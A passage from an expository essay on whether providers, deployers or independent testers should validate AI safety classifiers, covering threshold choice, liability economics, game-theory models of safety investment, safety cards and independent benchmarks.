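Suppose half the messages in the provider's test set are harmful, but only one in a thousand is harmful at the children's service. A message with a score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 of being harmful in the test set, but only about 0.009 to 1 at the service. That is a probability of 0.9%, just below the service's 1% threshold, which corresponds to a score of about 0.91 on the provider's scale. If the service had entered 0.01 instead, it would have flagged messages with as little as a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful. Anyone at the service who is unhappy about ignoring a score of 0.9 probably thinks that a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

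A deployer with labelled examples from its own service can handle bad scores in two ways. It can fit a correction that turns them into probabilities, or it can try many thresholds on the examples and keep the one with the lowest total misclassification cost. The second method, described in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), is simpler, but Silva Filho and colleagues note that the deployer would have to repeat the search whenever its misclassification costs or prevalence changed. Customers of hosted services may need one of these methods too. Liu and colleagues left such services out of their tests because the services' scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

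### Choosing a threshold and measuring errors

A provider that can't choose the threshold can still publish error rates at several thresholds and let each deployer pick one. Suppose a provider publishes error rates at the two thresholds below, and the children's service and the fiction site each receive 100,000 messages, 1% of them harmful. The costs are the same as before.

| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Cost to children's service | Cost to fiction site |
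|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold (misses 5%, false alarm rate 5%) | 50 | 4,950 | 9,900 | 5,150 |
| High threshold (misses 20%, false alarm rate 0.5%) | 200 | 495 | 20,295 | 1,295 |

The children's service should choose the low threshold and the fiction site the high one. Both can decide from the same measurements without running a test. Choosing a threshold means judging which mistakes are worse, and a deployer can't reasonably leave that to a provider that doesn't know its users. Measuring error rates is a factual task, and the provider could do it for both services if the rates were the same on their messages as on its own test set. Often they aren't, and then someone has to measure again on the service's own messages.

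A provider can also suggest thresholds. Ding and colleagues' classifier, FlexGuard, scores risk from 0 to 100, and they recommend thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. With these defaults, its average F1 on prompts was 80.3, against 81.8 with thresholds chosen on labelled examples. The difference was small on average, but it was more than five points on answers under the loose policy. The test favoured the defaults because the researchers defined its severity levels the same way as FlexGuard's scores. A deployer with an unusual policy could expect worse results from them.

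### Models that the provider cannot watch

The argument from open weights concerns models that anyone can download, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Deployers run it "on infrastructure you control", as OpenAI puts it, and OpenAI doesn't offer it through its own API. Once the homework firm has downloaded the model, OpenAI receives neither the students' messages nor the firm's policy. It also can't tell whether the firm has retrained the model, compressed it to fit a cheaper machine or left out the required message format, any of which could change the model's errors. The way an application presents its material can also affect the results. *UniGuard* (2026) found that an uncalibrated classifier's confidence scores were not stable across formats. If a software update at the firm broke the classifier, only the firm would be able to notice.

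This argument is much weaker for hosted services, which do receive their customers' traffic. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* gives the example of Shell, which uses Microsoft's service to check every input and output on its internal AI platform. A host could tell a customer that its share of flagged messages had suddenly doubled, which the provider of a downloaded model can't do. But to count errors, someone still has to read the messages and label them under the customer's policy, and a school might not want Microsoft's staff to read what its students write. South Australia's education department did some local testing itself by piloting a chatbot with Microsoft's classifier among nearly 1,500 students and 150 teachers in eight schools, a far larger trial than a five-person firm could arrange.

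The provider of a downloaded model can't do local validation because it can't see the deployment, but that doesn't mean the deployer should have to manage without help. Goh and colleagues, who wrote their guide for teams that build applications, worry that the guide may "shift the burden of evaluation away from frontier model developers", and say that tests of applications should add to those developers' own tests, not replace them. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) go further in their discussion of medical AI, *Moving beyond the benchmarks*. They insist that evaluation be local but want vendors to supply ready-made tools for it instead of "treating validation as purchaser responsibility".

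Bielick and colleagues also question whether hospitals that lack the resources to evaluate an AI system safely should use one. This form of deployer responsibility would be demanding for the homework firm. If the firm couldn't find out how many suicidal students its classifier misses, even with the provider's help, it would have to stop relying on the classifier to find them.

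## The case for making providers responsible

If the homework firm can't test a classifier, it must either give it up, along with whatever protection it offered students, or let students depend on something that nobody has checked. People who would make providers responsible think a five-person firm should never face this choice. They think a provider that advertises a classifier for some use should have to show, before release, that it works well enough for that use.

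Under a strict rule of this kind, a provider that advertised a classifier for finding signs of self-harm in teenagers' messages would have to measure the classifier's miss rate and false alarm rate on such messages, in every advertised language, and meet a minimum standard. Microsoft could claim support for more than 100 languages only after testing its classifier in all of them. Deployers would still choose their own thresholds, but they would use error rates that somebody else had measured.

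Supporters of this view mostly write about AI in general. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, the AI Now Institute and researchers from several other organisations published a policy brief on general-purpose AI, which more than 50 people and institutions signed. They argued that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, because this leaves responsibility with companies that "lack the resources, access, and ability to mitigate all risks". The homework firm fits that description well. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, is more closely related to safety classifiers, though its recommendations are milder. It recommends that providers supply model cards, detailed tutorials, thresholds for specific uses and warnings about limits.

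### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The main argument for this view comes from the economics of accident law. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed holding liable whoever could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider". Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain in a survey of liability rules that if bargaining were free, the people involved would arrange for the cheapest cost avoider to prevent the accident, but that courts would need to step in because bargaining in advance usually costs too much. A thousand firms that use the same classifier have probably never met, and each would prefer the others to pay the provider for a better test.

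The cheapest solution is the one with the lowest total cost, including the harm that remains. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, writes this total as:

x + p(x)h

Here x is the amount spent on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident after spending that amount, and h is the harm an accident would do. Extra care is worthwhile if it reduces expected harm by more than it costs.

This could favour the provider, as in a hypothetical case where 1,000 deployers use the same classifier and each would cause $10,000 of expected harm without any testing. Each deployer could spend $5,000 on its own test, or the provider could spend $500,000 on one shared test. The deployers' tests would largely repeat one another and prevent 30% of the harm, while the shared test would prevent 50%.

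| Who tests | Cost of testing | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Each deployer separately | $5 million | $7 million | $12 million |
| The provider, once | $0.5 million | $5 million | $5.5 million |

With these figures, separate testing is worse than no testing, because each deployer spends $5,000 to prevent $3,000 of harm. The shared test costs $500 per deployer and prevents $5,000 of harm.

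A shared test can be cheaper, and it can also be more precise because it can use more examples. Suppose $5,000 pays for 100 labelled messages about self-harm, and the classifier misses 20 of them. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. If the classifier missed the same share of 10,000 messages, the range would shrink to about 19% to 21%. A thousand deployers who each labelled 100 messages would have even more between them, but they would get a more precise estimate only if they pooled their results.

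The provider's advantage depends on the classifier having many deployers and on the shared test preventing a reasonable amount of harm. With fewer than 100 deployers, separate tests would cost less than the shared one. If the shared test's results were a poor guide to performance in real products, it might prevent only 10% of the harm, while good local tests prevented 60%. Testing and the remaining harm would then cost $9.5 million in total with the shared test and $9 million with local tests.

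For similar reasons, research on AI liability often favours making developers responsible. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites studies finding that developers tend to be the cheapest cost avoiders, and that operators can do less to prevent harm when a model is more autonomous or when the developer knows much more about it than they do. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, observe that autonomous AI shifts control from users towards producers. A safety classifier only labels messages, so the point about autonomy hardly applies, but the point about knowledge does. However, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours exclusive developer liability only for certain catastrophic accidents, which would not include failing to notice a student in distress.

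### What only the provider knows and can repair

*Product liability for defective AI* (Buiten, 2024) proposes judging whether an AI product is defective by how much the producer and the user each control a risk and know about it. The provider has more control over many faults in a safety classifier and knows more about them. It knows which languages, age groups and kinds of message the training data covered. IBM chose to disclose that it trained Granite Guardian only on English, which is how the homework firm knows.

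A provider can check whether its training data included a public benchmark. If it did, the classifier may score well only because it was trained on the test data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, explain that outsiders can't measure this overlap directly without the training data. Of the 30 language models they looked at, only nine had developers who had disclosed information about overlap, four by releasing their training data and five by publishing their methods and statistics. Developers of three more models provided information after the researchers contacted them. Zhang and colleagues want every developer that reports results on a public test set to publish overlap statistics, the training data or both. They studied language models in general, but a deployer has the same problem when reading a safety classifier's score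 on a public benchmark.

Finding a fault is of limited use to a deployer that can't repair it. The homework firm could lower its threshold or reword its policy. With the right skills it could also retrain a downloaded model, but nobody there has ever trained one. A provider can fix a fault once for all its customers. The vendor in Tuzhykov's study did this by changing the software around its model, which none of its customers could have done.

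Outsiders can still do some of the measuring. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested many classifiers against policies for particular fields, including US state guidance on AI in schools. On the school policies, Amazon's service caught an average of 33% of violations across seven categories, with a range of 20% to 62%. Microsoft's caught 0.1%, so a school shouldn't expect it to enforce such guidance with the settings tested. This result doesn't show that Microsoft's service is bad at detecting self-harm, because Microsoft built it around four kinds of harm and the guidance may cover quite different problems. The study shows that one team can test many products for a specific use, but the researchers could not see the services' training data or fix the services.

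### Deployers who never test

When the deployer of a homework chatbot skips testing the classifier, the students bear most of the risk. They didn't choose the classifier, and neither they nor their parents are likely to know its miss rate. Shavell points out that customers who knew a product's risks perfectly would pay less for risky products, which would give firms a reason to make their products safer. Students and parents who don't know the risks can't put this pressure on the deployer.

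The threat of a lawsuit may not get a small firm to test its classifier either. Suppose a $5,000 test would remove a 1% chance of a failure that does $2 million of harm. The test prevents $20,000 of expected harm, so it is worthwhile for society. But a firm with only $200,000 can lose no more than that, so the test saves it an expected $2,000. A firm that cared only about its own money would skip the test. Economists call a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". Shavell lists several remedies, including safety regulation and making a party with some control over the firm liable for it. A provider has some control over the harm because it can improve the classifier, though it doesn't run the firm.

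Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors in choosing between safety rules in advance and liability afterwards: whether regulators or private parties know more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. The homework firm couldn't pay for a serious failure, and it might well escape a lawsuit, because a family may never learn that a classifier missed a message. Both points favour rules in advance. Regulators probably know less about classifiers than the companies that make them, which weakens the case for rules. Requiring providers to produce evidence would partly solve this, because regulators would not have to design the tests themselves.

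### Why rules for many small firms are hard to apply

These arguments show that somebody should make sure testing happens, but the law could put that duty on deployers instead. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, explain why that would be difficult. They studied "downstream developers", who modify another developer's foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks). There seem to be thousands of them, from individuals to multinational companies, and a single set of rules is unlikely to suit them all. Their numbers can also grow quickly. A Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year.

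Complying with rules often costs small firms proportionately more. Williams and colleagues expect that some would leave the market or never enter it, and that others would break the rules because they lacked the money to comply or didn't expect to be caught. If every firm had to write a detailed argument that its system was safe, there might be too few experts to write them, and regulators might lack the resources to check them thoroughly. Even a conscientious firm may know too little about the original model to identify the risks.

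For these reasons, Williams and colleagues expect that rules will be needed for upstream developers, the companies that make the original models. These companies generally have more resources, and many already do some of the work. Rules could require them to test how modifications might increase risk, share information about a model's limits and describe the conditions for safe use. The paper compares this to US rules that require makers of food additives to give food producers adequate directions for staying within safe limits. Similar directions for a safety classifier might state the longest message it can judge reliably and how often it misses indirect references to suicide.

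Williams and colleagues don't think rules for upstream developers would be enough. An upstream developer can't predict every modification, and many of the possible controls would be impractical for models that anyone can download. The developer might also ban useful modifications to protect itself. Williams and colleagues recommend monitoring harm from modified models and being prepared to regulate a limited group of downstream developers. These would be developers who modify an already regulated model and either knowingly alter its safeguards significantly or have other reasons to think they may have created an unacceptable risk. They would have to register with the authorities and show either that their changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had taken effective measures against it.

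Applying this to safety classifiers requires an inference. Williams and colleagues exclude firms that use a model as it is, so their proposals would not cover a homework firm that used Granite Guardian unchanged. They are also concerned about modifications that make a model more dangerous, while a classifier can fail without being modified. But their points about numbers, costs and limited knowledge also apply to deployers of classifiers. So does their case for some downstream rules, because a provider can't vouch for a classifier that a deployer has retrained.

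### How providers might respond

Providers might stop releasing free classifiers if they had to prove that the classifiers worked. Schäfer and Schönenberger report that many manufacturers left their markets entirely as damages grew and insurance became very expensive. A provider that earns nothing from a classifier has even less reason to stay. The homework firm might then have no classifier, not even one that catches only half of the messages about self-harm.

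However, a duty to test is less frightening than liability for every failure, because the provider can estimate the cost in advance. Companies as large as Meta and IBM could afford a $500,000 test, and they already do some testing. A university group probably couldn't, but if the duty covered only advertised uses, the group could still release its classifier for research. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) favours joint liability for developers and deployers of continuously updated systems, but it would hold the deployer liable first when the deployer adapts an open model for a specific purpose. This would also keep more free models available, but the homework firm would be no better off.

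If the duty covers only advertised uses, providers might narrow those uses until none are left. A provider could label its classifier "for research only" while knowing that hundreds of chatbots rely on it. Some narrowing would help if it removed untested claims, and a company selling a classifier would lose customers if it disclaimed every use they wanted. The provider of a free classifier has no sales to lose, so the rule would have to cover uses that the provider could easily foresee, even if its model card excludes them. Foreseeability can be hard to prove for a general-purpose model, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in its summary of a statement on English law. It should be easier to prove for a classifier with a "Self-Harm" category, because the provider should expect a chatbot company to use it to look for suicidal users.

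Providers that charge for their classifiers would probably pass the cost of testing on to customers. In the hypothetical example, this would add $500 to each deployer's bill, a tenth of what the deployer would pay to run its own test. Calabresi wanted the prices of risky activities to include the cost of their accidents, and Polinsky and Shavell (2010) discuss price signals as a benefit of product liability. At a higher price, the homework firm would see more of the true cost of letting teenagers confide in a chatbot. It is also better to pay for tests than for lawsuits. Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives.

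This reply is much weaker for small providers. A provider with 20 customers would have to charge each of them $25,000 for the same test, and would probably lose them to a larger competitor. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* puts less weight on barriers to new companies, partly because some scholars expect the AI industry to produce natural monopolies anyway. That may be true of the most advanced AI models, but much smaller organisations can build a safety classifier.

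Making only providers responsible could also make deployers careless. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that people who can't be held liable for the harm they cause will take as little care as possible, because care costs them money and the harm doesn't. They apply the idea of the cheapest cost avoider to accidents that one party can prevent alone, and treat accidents that require care from both sides separately. A provider can prevent many of the misses that result from poor training data, but it can't help a student whose message the classifier flagged correctly if the homework firm sent the alert to an inbox nobody reads.

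## The case for dividing the duty or using independent testers

Suppose a student tells a homework chatbot that she wants to die. The classifier has to flag her message, and then someone at the firm that deployed the chatbot has to respond. The provider can make the flag more likely and the firm can make the response faster, but neither has much control over the other's part. Supporters of a divided duty conclude that each party should test what it controls.

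Some writers who lean towards making either the provider or the deployer responsible, such as Goh and colleagues and Williams and colleagues, accept part of the case for dividing the duty. Others would give some of the work to an independent tester, because a provider testing its own product can choose a test that makes it look good, and a five-person firm deploying the product is in no position to object.

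### Who would test what

Under a divided duty, the provider would measure the errors that many customers are likely to share, and each deployer would check whether those measurements hold in its own product. The tasks could be divided like this:

| Party | Task | Written result |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Measure errors for every advertised category and language, at several thresholds | A table of miss rates and false alarm rates |
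| Provider | Label a test set under a stated policy | The test set, which deployers can rerun |
| Provider | Repeat the tests before changing the model or the software around it | A notice with the new error rates |
| Deployer | Write a policy and choose a threshold | The policy, the threshold and the reasons for both |
| Deployer | Run a short acceptance test on the finished product | Dated results, including how long a person took to respond to a test alert |
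| Deployer | Monitor flags and complaints after launch | A log, and fault reports to the provider |

Suppose a provider reported that its classifier misses 10% of English messages about self-harm and has a false alarm rate of 2%. From these figures, the homework firm would know to expect nearly 2,000 false flags a day. Before testing anything, it might choose a higher threshold or decide that a flag should only bring up a helpline banner.

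The firm would then rerun the provider's test set. If its results were much worse than the provider's, the firm had probably installed the classifier incorrectly, for example by leaving the chatbot's reply in the text.

Next, the firm would try 50 messages about self-harm worded the way its own students write. If the true miss rate were 10%, the classifier would miss about five and have only about a 2% chance of missing ten or more, so ten misses would be a good reason to delay the launch. If the true rate were 30%, it would miss at least ten about 96% of the time. The test is much worse at detecting a smaller gap. If the true rate were 20%, the firm would see fewer than ten misses 44% of the time and launch anyway, so a test this small is useful only because the provider has already done a large one.

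False alarms are easier to check. Harm is so rare that the firm could run 1,000 ordinary messages through the classifier and treat nearly every flag as false. The firm should get about 20 flags. If it got 60, something in the students' messages, perhaps algebra questions about elimination, would be triggering false alarms. Finally, an employee could send a worrying message through the finished chatbot and time a colleague's response.

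After launch, the firm could send the same few dozen messages every week and compare the verdicts. On a hosted service, a sudden change would reveal an update like the one in Tuzhykov's study.

Some providers would have to reveal more than they do now. *Poly-Guard* leaves out score-based measures because many hosted services, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, don't expose a score for how unsafe an item is. Outsiders can test the settings such a service offers, but only the provider can publish error rates across the full range of thresholds.

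### A division for AI companions

In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division for companion chatbots, which play a character such as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. They interviewed 16 users and ran a two-week study with 102 participants, who spent the first week chatting with characters on a platform the researchers had built. The researchers ran all 17,305 exchanges through OpenAI's moderation service, and two of them checked the flags.

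A participant asked a chatbot playing Walter White, the drug manufacturer in *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison. The chatbot stayed in character and chose death. Deng and colleagues count this as a self-harm risk because the system could not reliably distinguish role-play from a real decision. A provider that tested the underlying model only as a polite assistant would not see this answer. According to Deng and colleagues, providers usually test a few fixed roles, such as a helpful assistant or a shopping assistant, and leave most of the characters on companion platforms untested.

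Deng and colleagues propose that model providers test safety across a wide range of personalities and disclose which ones cause failures. Platforms would test the character prompts, memory settings and other features they use. Neither party could easily do the other's work, because the provider doesn't control how a platform sets up its characters. They admit this would cost money, but expect existing tools for automated attacks on models to make it cheaper than testing every character individually. They also think separate duties would give regulators and outside auditors a clearer basis for judging a platform.

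The study is better evidence that context matters than that this division would work, because the researchers didn't try the division with any provider or platform. Chatting with mentors and supportive friends raised the average mood in every group of users. In the most distressed group, average mood fell slightly after chats with romantic companions, although this could be due to chance. The proposal is also about the models that play the characters, so it would need some adapting for safety classifiers. A classifier's provider could measure its errors on sincere, joking and fictional messages about death, and the platform could test it on conversations with its own characters.

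The study also gives a reason for leaving monitoring to the deployer. Participants with low levels of depression, loneliness and anxiety had the largest share of flagged exchanges, at 24%, compared with 6% to 11% in the three more vulnerable groups. Most flags were for violence or harassment, often in fictional scenes, and only 70 exchanges (0.4%) were flagged for self-harm. A platform that counted flags to find vulnerable users would mostly find the least vulnerable ones instead. Deng and colleagues suggest giving more weight to rare categories such as self-harm, and tracking when flags first appear in a conversation, how long they continue and whether they return on other days. The deployer can do this because it has the whole conversation history, which the provider of a downloaded classifier does not have.

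However, the researchers checked only the exchanges that OpenAI's service flagged, so they couldn't tell how many worrying messages it missed. A platform that monitored only flagged exchanges wouldn't be able to tell either.

### A card for handing over the results

If the provider and deployer divide the work, the deployer needs a document with the provider's results. The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose could serve as a starting point. In its template, a developer records which other models influenced its model, how it trained the model to behave safely, how the model responds to harmful requests and what remains untested. Chae and colleagues want concrete statements that a reader can check. In the template's example, a developer reports that the model refuses 95% of direct harmful requests and fills in separate results for rephrased requests, role-play and conversations that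 escalate gradually.

The template needs changes before it would suit a classifier. Its checklist for self-harm covers whether the model refuses to describe suicide methods, responds supportively to someone in crisis and suggests emergency resources. These are things a chatbot does. A classifier's card would need a miss rate and a false alarm rate instead, along with a description of the test messages. An entry might read:

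*Self-harm, English, threshold 0.3: misses 10%, false alarms 2%. Tested on 2,000 messages written by adults. Not tested on messages from teenagers.*

The homework firm would know from the last sentence what to put in its own test.

Chae and colleagues made numerical results optional because they think a model's origins matter more than its benchmark scores. They argue that nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which other systems shaped it. For a classifier, numerical results should come first, because a deployer needs them to choose a threshold. Origins still matter, because if the provider used another model to label the training examples, the classifier may have learned that model's mistakes.

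Two parts of the template would need little change for a classifier card. One is a section for known failures and gaps, with a box to tick if nobody has systematically tested the model across languages. The other is a notice that the results apply to a single release, and that anyone who retrains the model should at least spot-check the main safety scenarios again. The card could also have a second page where the deployer records its policy, threshold and acceptance test results.

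Providers would still be reporting on themselves. Chae and colleagues accept that developers may disclose selectively, and suggest backing up the cards with outside audits, checks by the platforms that host models and community benchmarks. They also discuss evidence that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices and nutrition labels often fail to inform people, but reply that the readers of model cards have more technical skill than ordinary consumers. This is true of many deployers but not of the homework firm, which would find one page of error rates more useful than the full nine-section template.

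### Why a weak rule for deployers can backfire

Dividing the duty also affects how much work each party chooses to do. Two papers study this with game theory, assuming that each party cares only about its own profit and expects the others to do the same. Both papers concern AI products in general and treat safety as something that companies pay to improve. In both, one company supplies an AI model and other companies adapt it, much as a provider supplies a classifier to deployers.

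Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a game between the creator of a general-purpose model and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use. The moves come in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the creator, the specialist or both.
2. The creator and the specialist agree how to split the revenue.
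3. The creator brings the product to a safety level s₀.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level s₁.

Nobody in this model pays for accidents. The companies care about safety only because a safer product earns more. Their profits are:

creator's profit = δ × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²

Here δ is the creator's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. Costs rise with the square of the effort, so each improvement is more expensive than the last. Either company can walk away if it expects a loss, and then both earn nothing.

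If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

| Rule | Creator's effort (s₀) | Final safety (s₁) | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Creator must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
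| Creator must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each company contributes 0.25. The specialist would add 0.25 whatever the creator did, so a creator that did nothing would have a product at 0.25 instead of 0.5 and lose half its revenue.

Surprisingly, the product in the second row satisfies the rule but is less safe than it would have been with no rule. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.40, the creator can do nothing and rely on the specialist to do all the work. The specialist complies because it still makes a small profit. The creator makes more profit than before because it loses only a little revenue and saves all its costs.

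Laufer and colleagues use a minimum of 0.49 in their example, where the loss of safety is tiny. They prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule of this kind backfires. The range of rules that backfire is wider when the creator's share is larger.

A strict rule for the specialist alone raises safety, but in the third row the specialist only breaks even. When both companies face a suitable minimum, the product is just as safe and both earn more than they would without any rule. They couldn't achieve this with an informal agreement, because once the creator had done its half, the specialist could raise its profit from 0.250 to 0.313 by contributing 0.25 instead of the promised 0.50. The creator would expect this and never make the extra effort. With a rule, each company can rely on the other to comply.

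In a second version of the model, companies must also choose the product's level of performance. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 such games numerically and again found weak rules that backfired. They also found that suitable standards for both companies could raise safety and performance together.

### Why another model finds no backfiring

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different conclusion about weak rules. In this model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, for instance on collecting more training data. Each firm then bargains separately with the provider over its fee, decides how much safety work to add, and finally decides how much to sell. Accidents lead to fines or reputational damage for the firms but not for the provider. The provider can still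 charge more for a safer model because it saves the firms money.

Each firm improves safety until further improvement would cost more than the accidents it would prevent. If the provider does less, the firms do more and reach the same level. A legal minimum below that level therefore changes nothing. A higher minimum makes the product safer and never leads the provider to spend less than before.

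The two models differ partly in how the downstream company reacts when the upstream company cuts back. Laufer and colleagues' specialist doesn't make up for the creator's missing work unless a rule forces it to, so a weak rule gives the creator a new way to save money by leaving work to the specialist. Tsoy's firms make up for it anyway, because they pay for the accidents and the first improvements prevent the most. The models also differ in when the price is set. Laufer and colleagues' creator agrees on its share of the revenue before doing any work, and keeps that share even if it leaves everything to the specialist. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee afterwards, so firms pay less for its model if it leaves them more work. Tsoy attributes the difference in results to Laufer and colleagues' simplified cost formula and the lack of direct modelling of competition and bargaining.

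The provider in Tsoy's model may still spend too little on safety. Suppose an improvement would cost the provider $60,000 and save ten firms $10,000 each, or $100,000 in total. If bargaining gives the provider half of those savings, it can recover only $50,000 and won't make the improvement. The firms would gain by jointly paying the remaining $10,000, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy suggests a regulator could subsidise the provider's safety work and recover part of the money through taxes on the companies involved. A minimum standard for the provider can also help, though one that is too strict might drive it out of the market.

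An extension of the model makes the provider liable for accidents as well. If the law moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and the amount of safety work and everyone's profits stay the same. Adding new liability encourages safety work by making each accident more expensive, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which discourages safety work. Tsoy finds that the added liability increases safety work overall when extra safety work can prevent most of the new costs.

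The homework firm resembles Laufer and colleagues' specialist more than it resembles Tsoy's firms. It would probably never have to pay for all the harm a missed message causes, so it has little financial reason to make up for a provider's poor testing. A weak rule that applied only to deployers might then give the provider an excuse to do less. But neither model fits a free classifier well. IBM doesn't charge for downloading Granite Guardian, so it can't use a higher fee to profit from improvements or to pass liability costs on to deployers.

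Both models also assume that every company knows how safe the product is when its turn comes, but companies often don't, which is why validation exists. If the creator stopped testing, both it and the specialist might fail to notice that the product had become less safe. The models give good reason to worry about a rule that applies only to deployers, but a regulator can't use them to decide how much testing to require from each party.

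### What independent tests cover

A deployer can rerun a provider's test set, but the provider chose what to put in it. An independent tester can choose different material and compare competing products on it. In July 2025, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn wrote in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that the only public and independent benchmark of such products covered few of them, in limited scenarios. They focused mainly on attacks and built a benchmark, BELLS, that varies how harmful a prompt is and how cleverly its author tries to avoid detection. Poly-Guard, which appeared a month earlier, compared 19 classifiers on field-specific policies.

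In 2026, *BELLS-O*, by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, added to the choice of independent tests by comparing 28 systems from 17 providers. It found that existing benchmarks often favour a vendor and leave out cost and speed, so it measured both. Speed matters to the homework firm, which has to check every message before the chatbot answers. CeSIA, the French non-profit behind the project, says on the project's website that it runs downloadable models and hosted services through the same software and publishes the results on a live leaderboard.

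An independent tester can also publish findings that would embarrass companies selling classifiers. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that handle several kinds of media, found that two of its three best performers were general-purpose models not specially trained for moderation. It combines scores for safety, utility and reliability, because a classifier can get a high safety score by flagging almost everything. OmniGuard-7B had the best combined score of the specially trained classifiers, 86.0, but a safety score of only 67.1. A buyer who looked only at safety would have ranked it well below Qwen3-Omni-30B, which scored 87.2 on safety.

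Once a test set is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten models from seven organisations. It reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts and suggests that test data may have leaked into training. A shared test set should therefore have a public part, which deployers can use to check their installation, and a secret part that only the tester can run.

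Even a good benchmark may not cover the deployer's use. CeSIA's project compares products for moderating content and for blocking attempts to manipulate a chatbot. Before relying on its leaderboard, the homework firm would need to know whether the test included messages from distressed teenagers, who aren't trying to manipulate the chatbot. The consultancy ML6 built its own test of 80,000 Dutch prompts. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) reports that a Cisco product did best, with an F1 of 0.845, and advises organisations to test classifiers in the languages and fields where they will use them. A Dutch tutoring company could use these results to shortlist products, but it would not learn how often each one misses messages about self-harm.

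### Who could run them and who would pay

These benchmarks rank products, but a deployer wants to know whether a product is good enough. A certifier could determine this by testing a classifier against a fixed standard for a stated use. The certificate would have to specify the version, language, policy and threshold. The homework firm could use a certificate with the wording "misses no more than 10% of English-speaking teenagers' messages about self-harm at a threshold of 0.3", but would learn very little from "safe for schools". A certificate for a hosted service would also have to lapse when the model changed, which could happen at any time with a service that updates automatically, like Amazon's.

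If providers paid for certificates and could choose among certifiers, a strict certifier would lose business to a lenient one. Tuzhykov's study has a milder version of this problem, because the vendor had hired the company that funded the study. Deployers could reasonably ask who chose the test messages and whether the provider could have stopped the tester from publishing a bad result.

A public testing body wouldn't depend on providers for its income. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has already built a benchmark for classifiers, GuardBench. A public body could keep its test messages secret and use them on many products. But taxpayers would have to pay for the testing, and officials would have to decide which uses to test first, so classifiers for homework chatbots might be tested long after those for hospitals and banks.

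Deployers in the same field could also set up a laboratory together. If 200 homework and tutoring companies each paid $2,500 a year, they would have $500,000 a year to employ clinicians, collect students' messages with permission and test every popular classifier on them. These tests would reflect what teenagers write much better than a general benchmark does, and the laboratory would have no reason to favour a particular provider. But each company would prefer to let the others pay and read the results for free. The laboratory could show its results only to members, but then parents and schools couldn't read them either.

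The homework firm would still need to run a short acceptance test of its own, no matter how good the independent tester was. An outside laboratory can't know that the firm has reworded the self-harm category, or that its alerts go to an employee who has left.

### When each side assumes the other has tested

The main objection to dividing the duty is that each party may assume the other has done the work, as Widder and Nafus found among AI engineers. An independent tester gives both of them another party to rely on. If a classifier failed to flag a suicidal student, the provider could blame the deployer's acceptance test, the deployer could blame the provider's card, and both could cite the tester's certificate.

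Supporters reply that this happens when the division is vague, and that having each party record its own results prevents it. If the provider has to publish a miss rate for self-harm in Spanish, anyone who reads the card can see when the figure is missing. The firm can likewise be required to keep dated results from its acceptance test, which a school can ask to see before buying the chatbot.

Companies can also engage in "safetywashing", which Chae and colleagues describe as satisfying formal measures without making a product meaningfully safer. The homework firm could test the classifier on its 50 messages, record that it missed 15 of them, and still launch on schedule. To prevent this, the firm would have to decide and record beforehand that ten misses will stop the launch.

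Both lists could still miss some faults. Hosted services can limit the length of each request, so the firm may have to split long essays. If the provider measured the classifier's errors correctly but only on short texts, and the firm used only short messages in its acceptance test, nobody has checked what happens when a split separates a worrying sentence from the one that explains it.

A default rule would settle most cases like this. The provider would be responsible for everything it advertises, and the deployer for any difference between its product and the test conditions on the card. The firm would therefore have to test the classifier on split essays. If the provider had left the conditions off the card, the firm couldn't know that its use was different, so the responsibility should stay with the provider.

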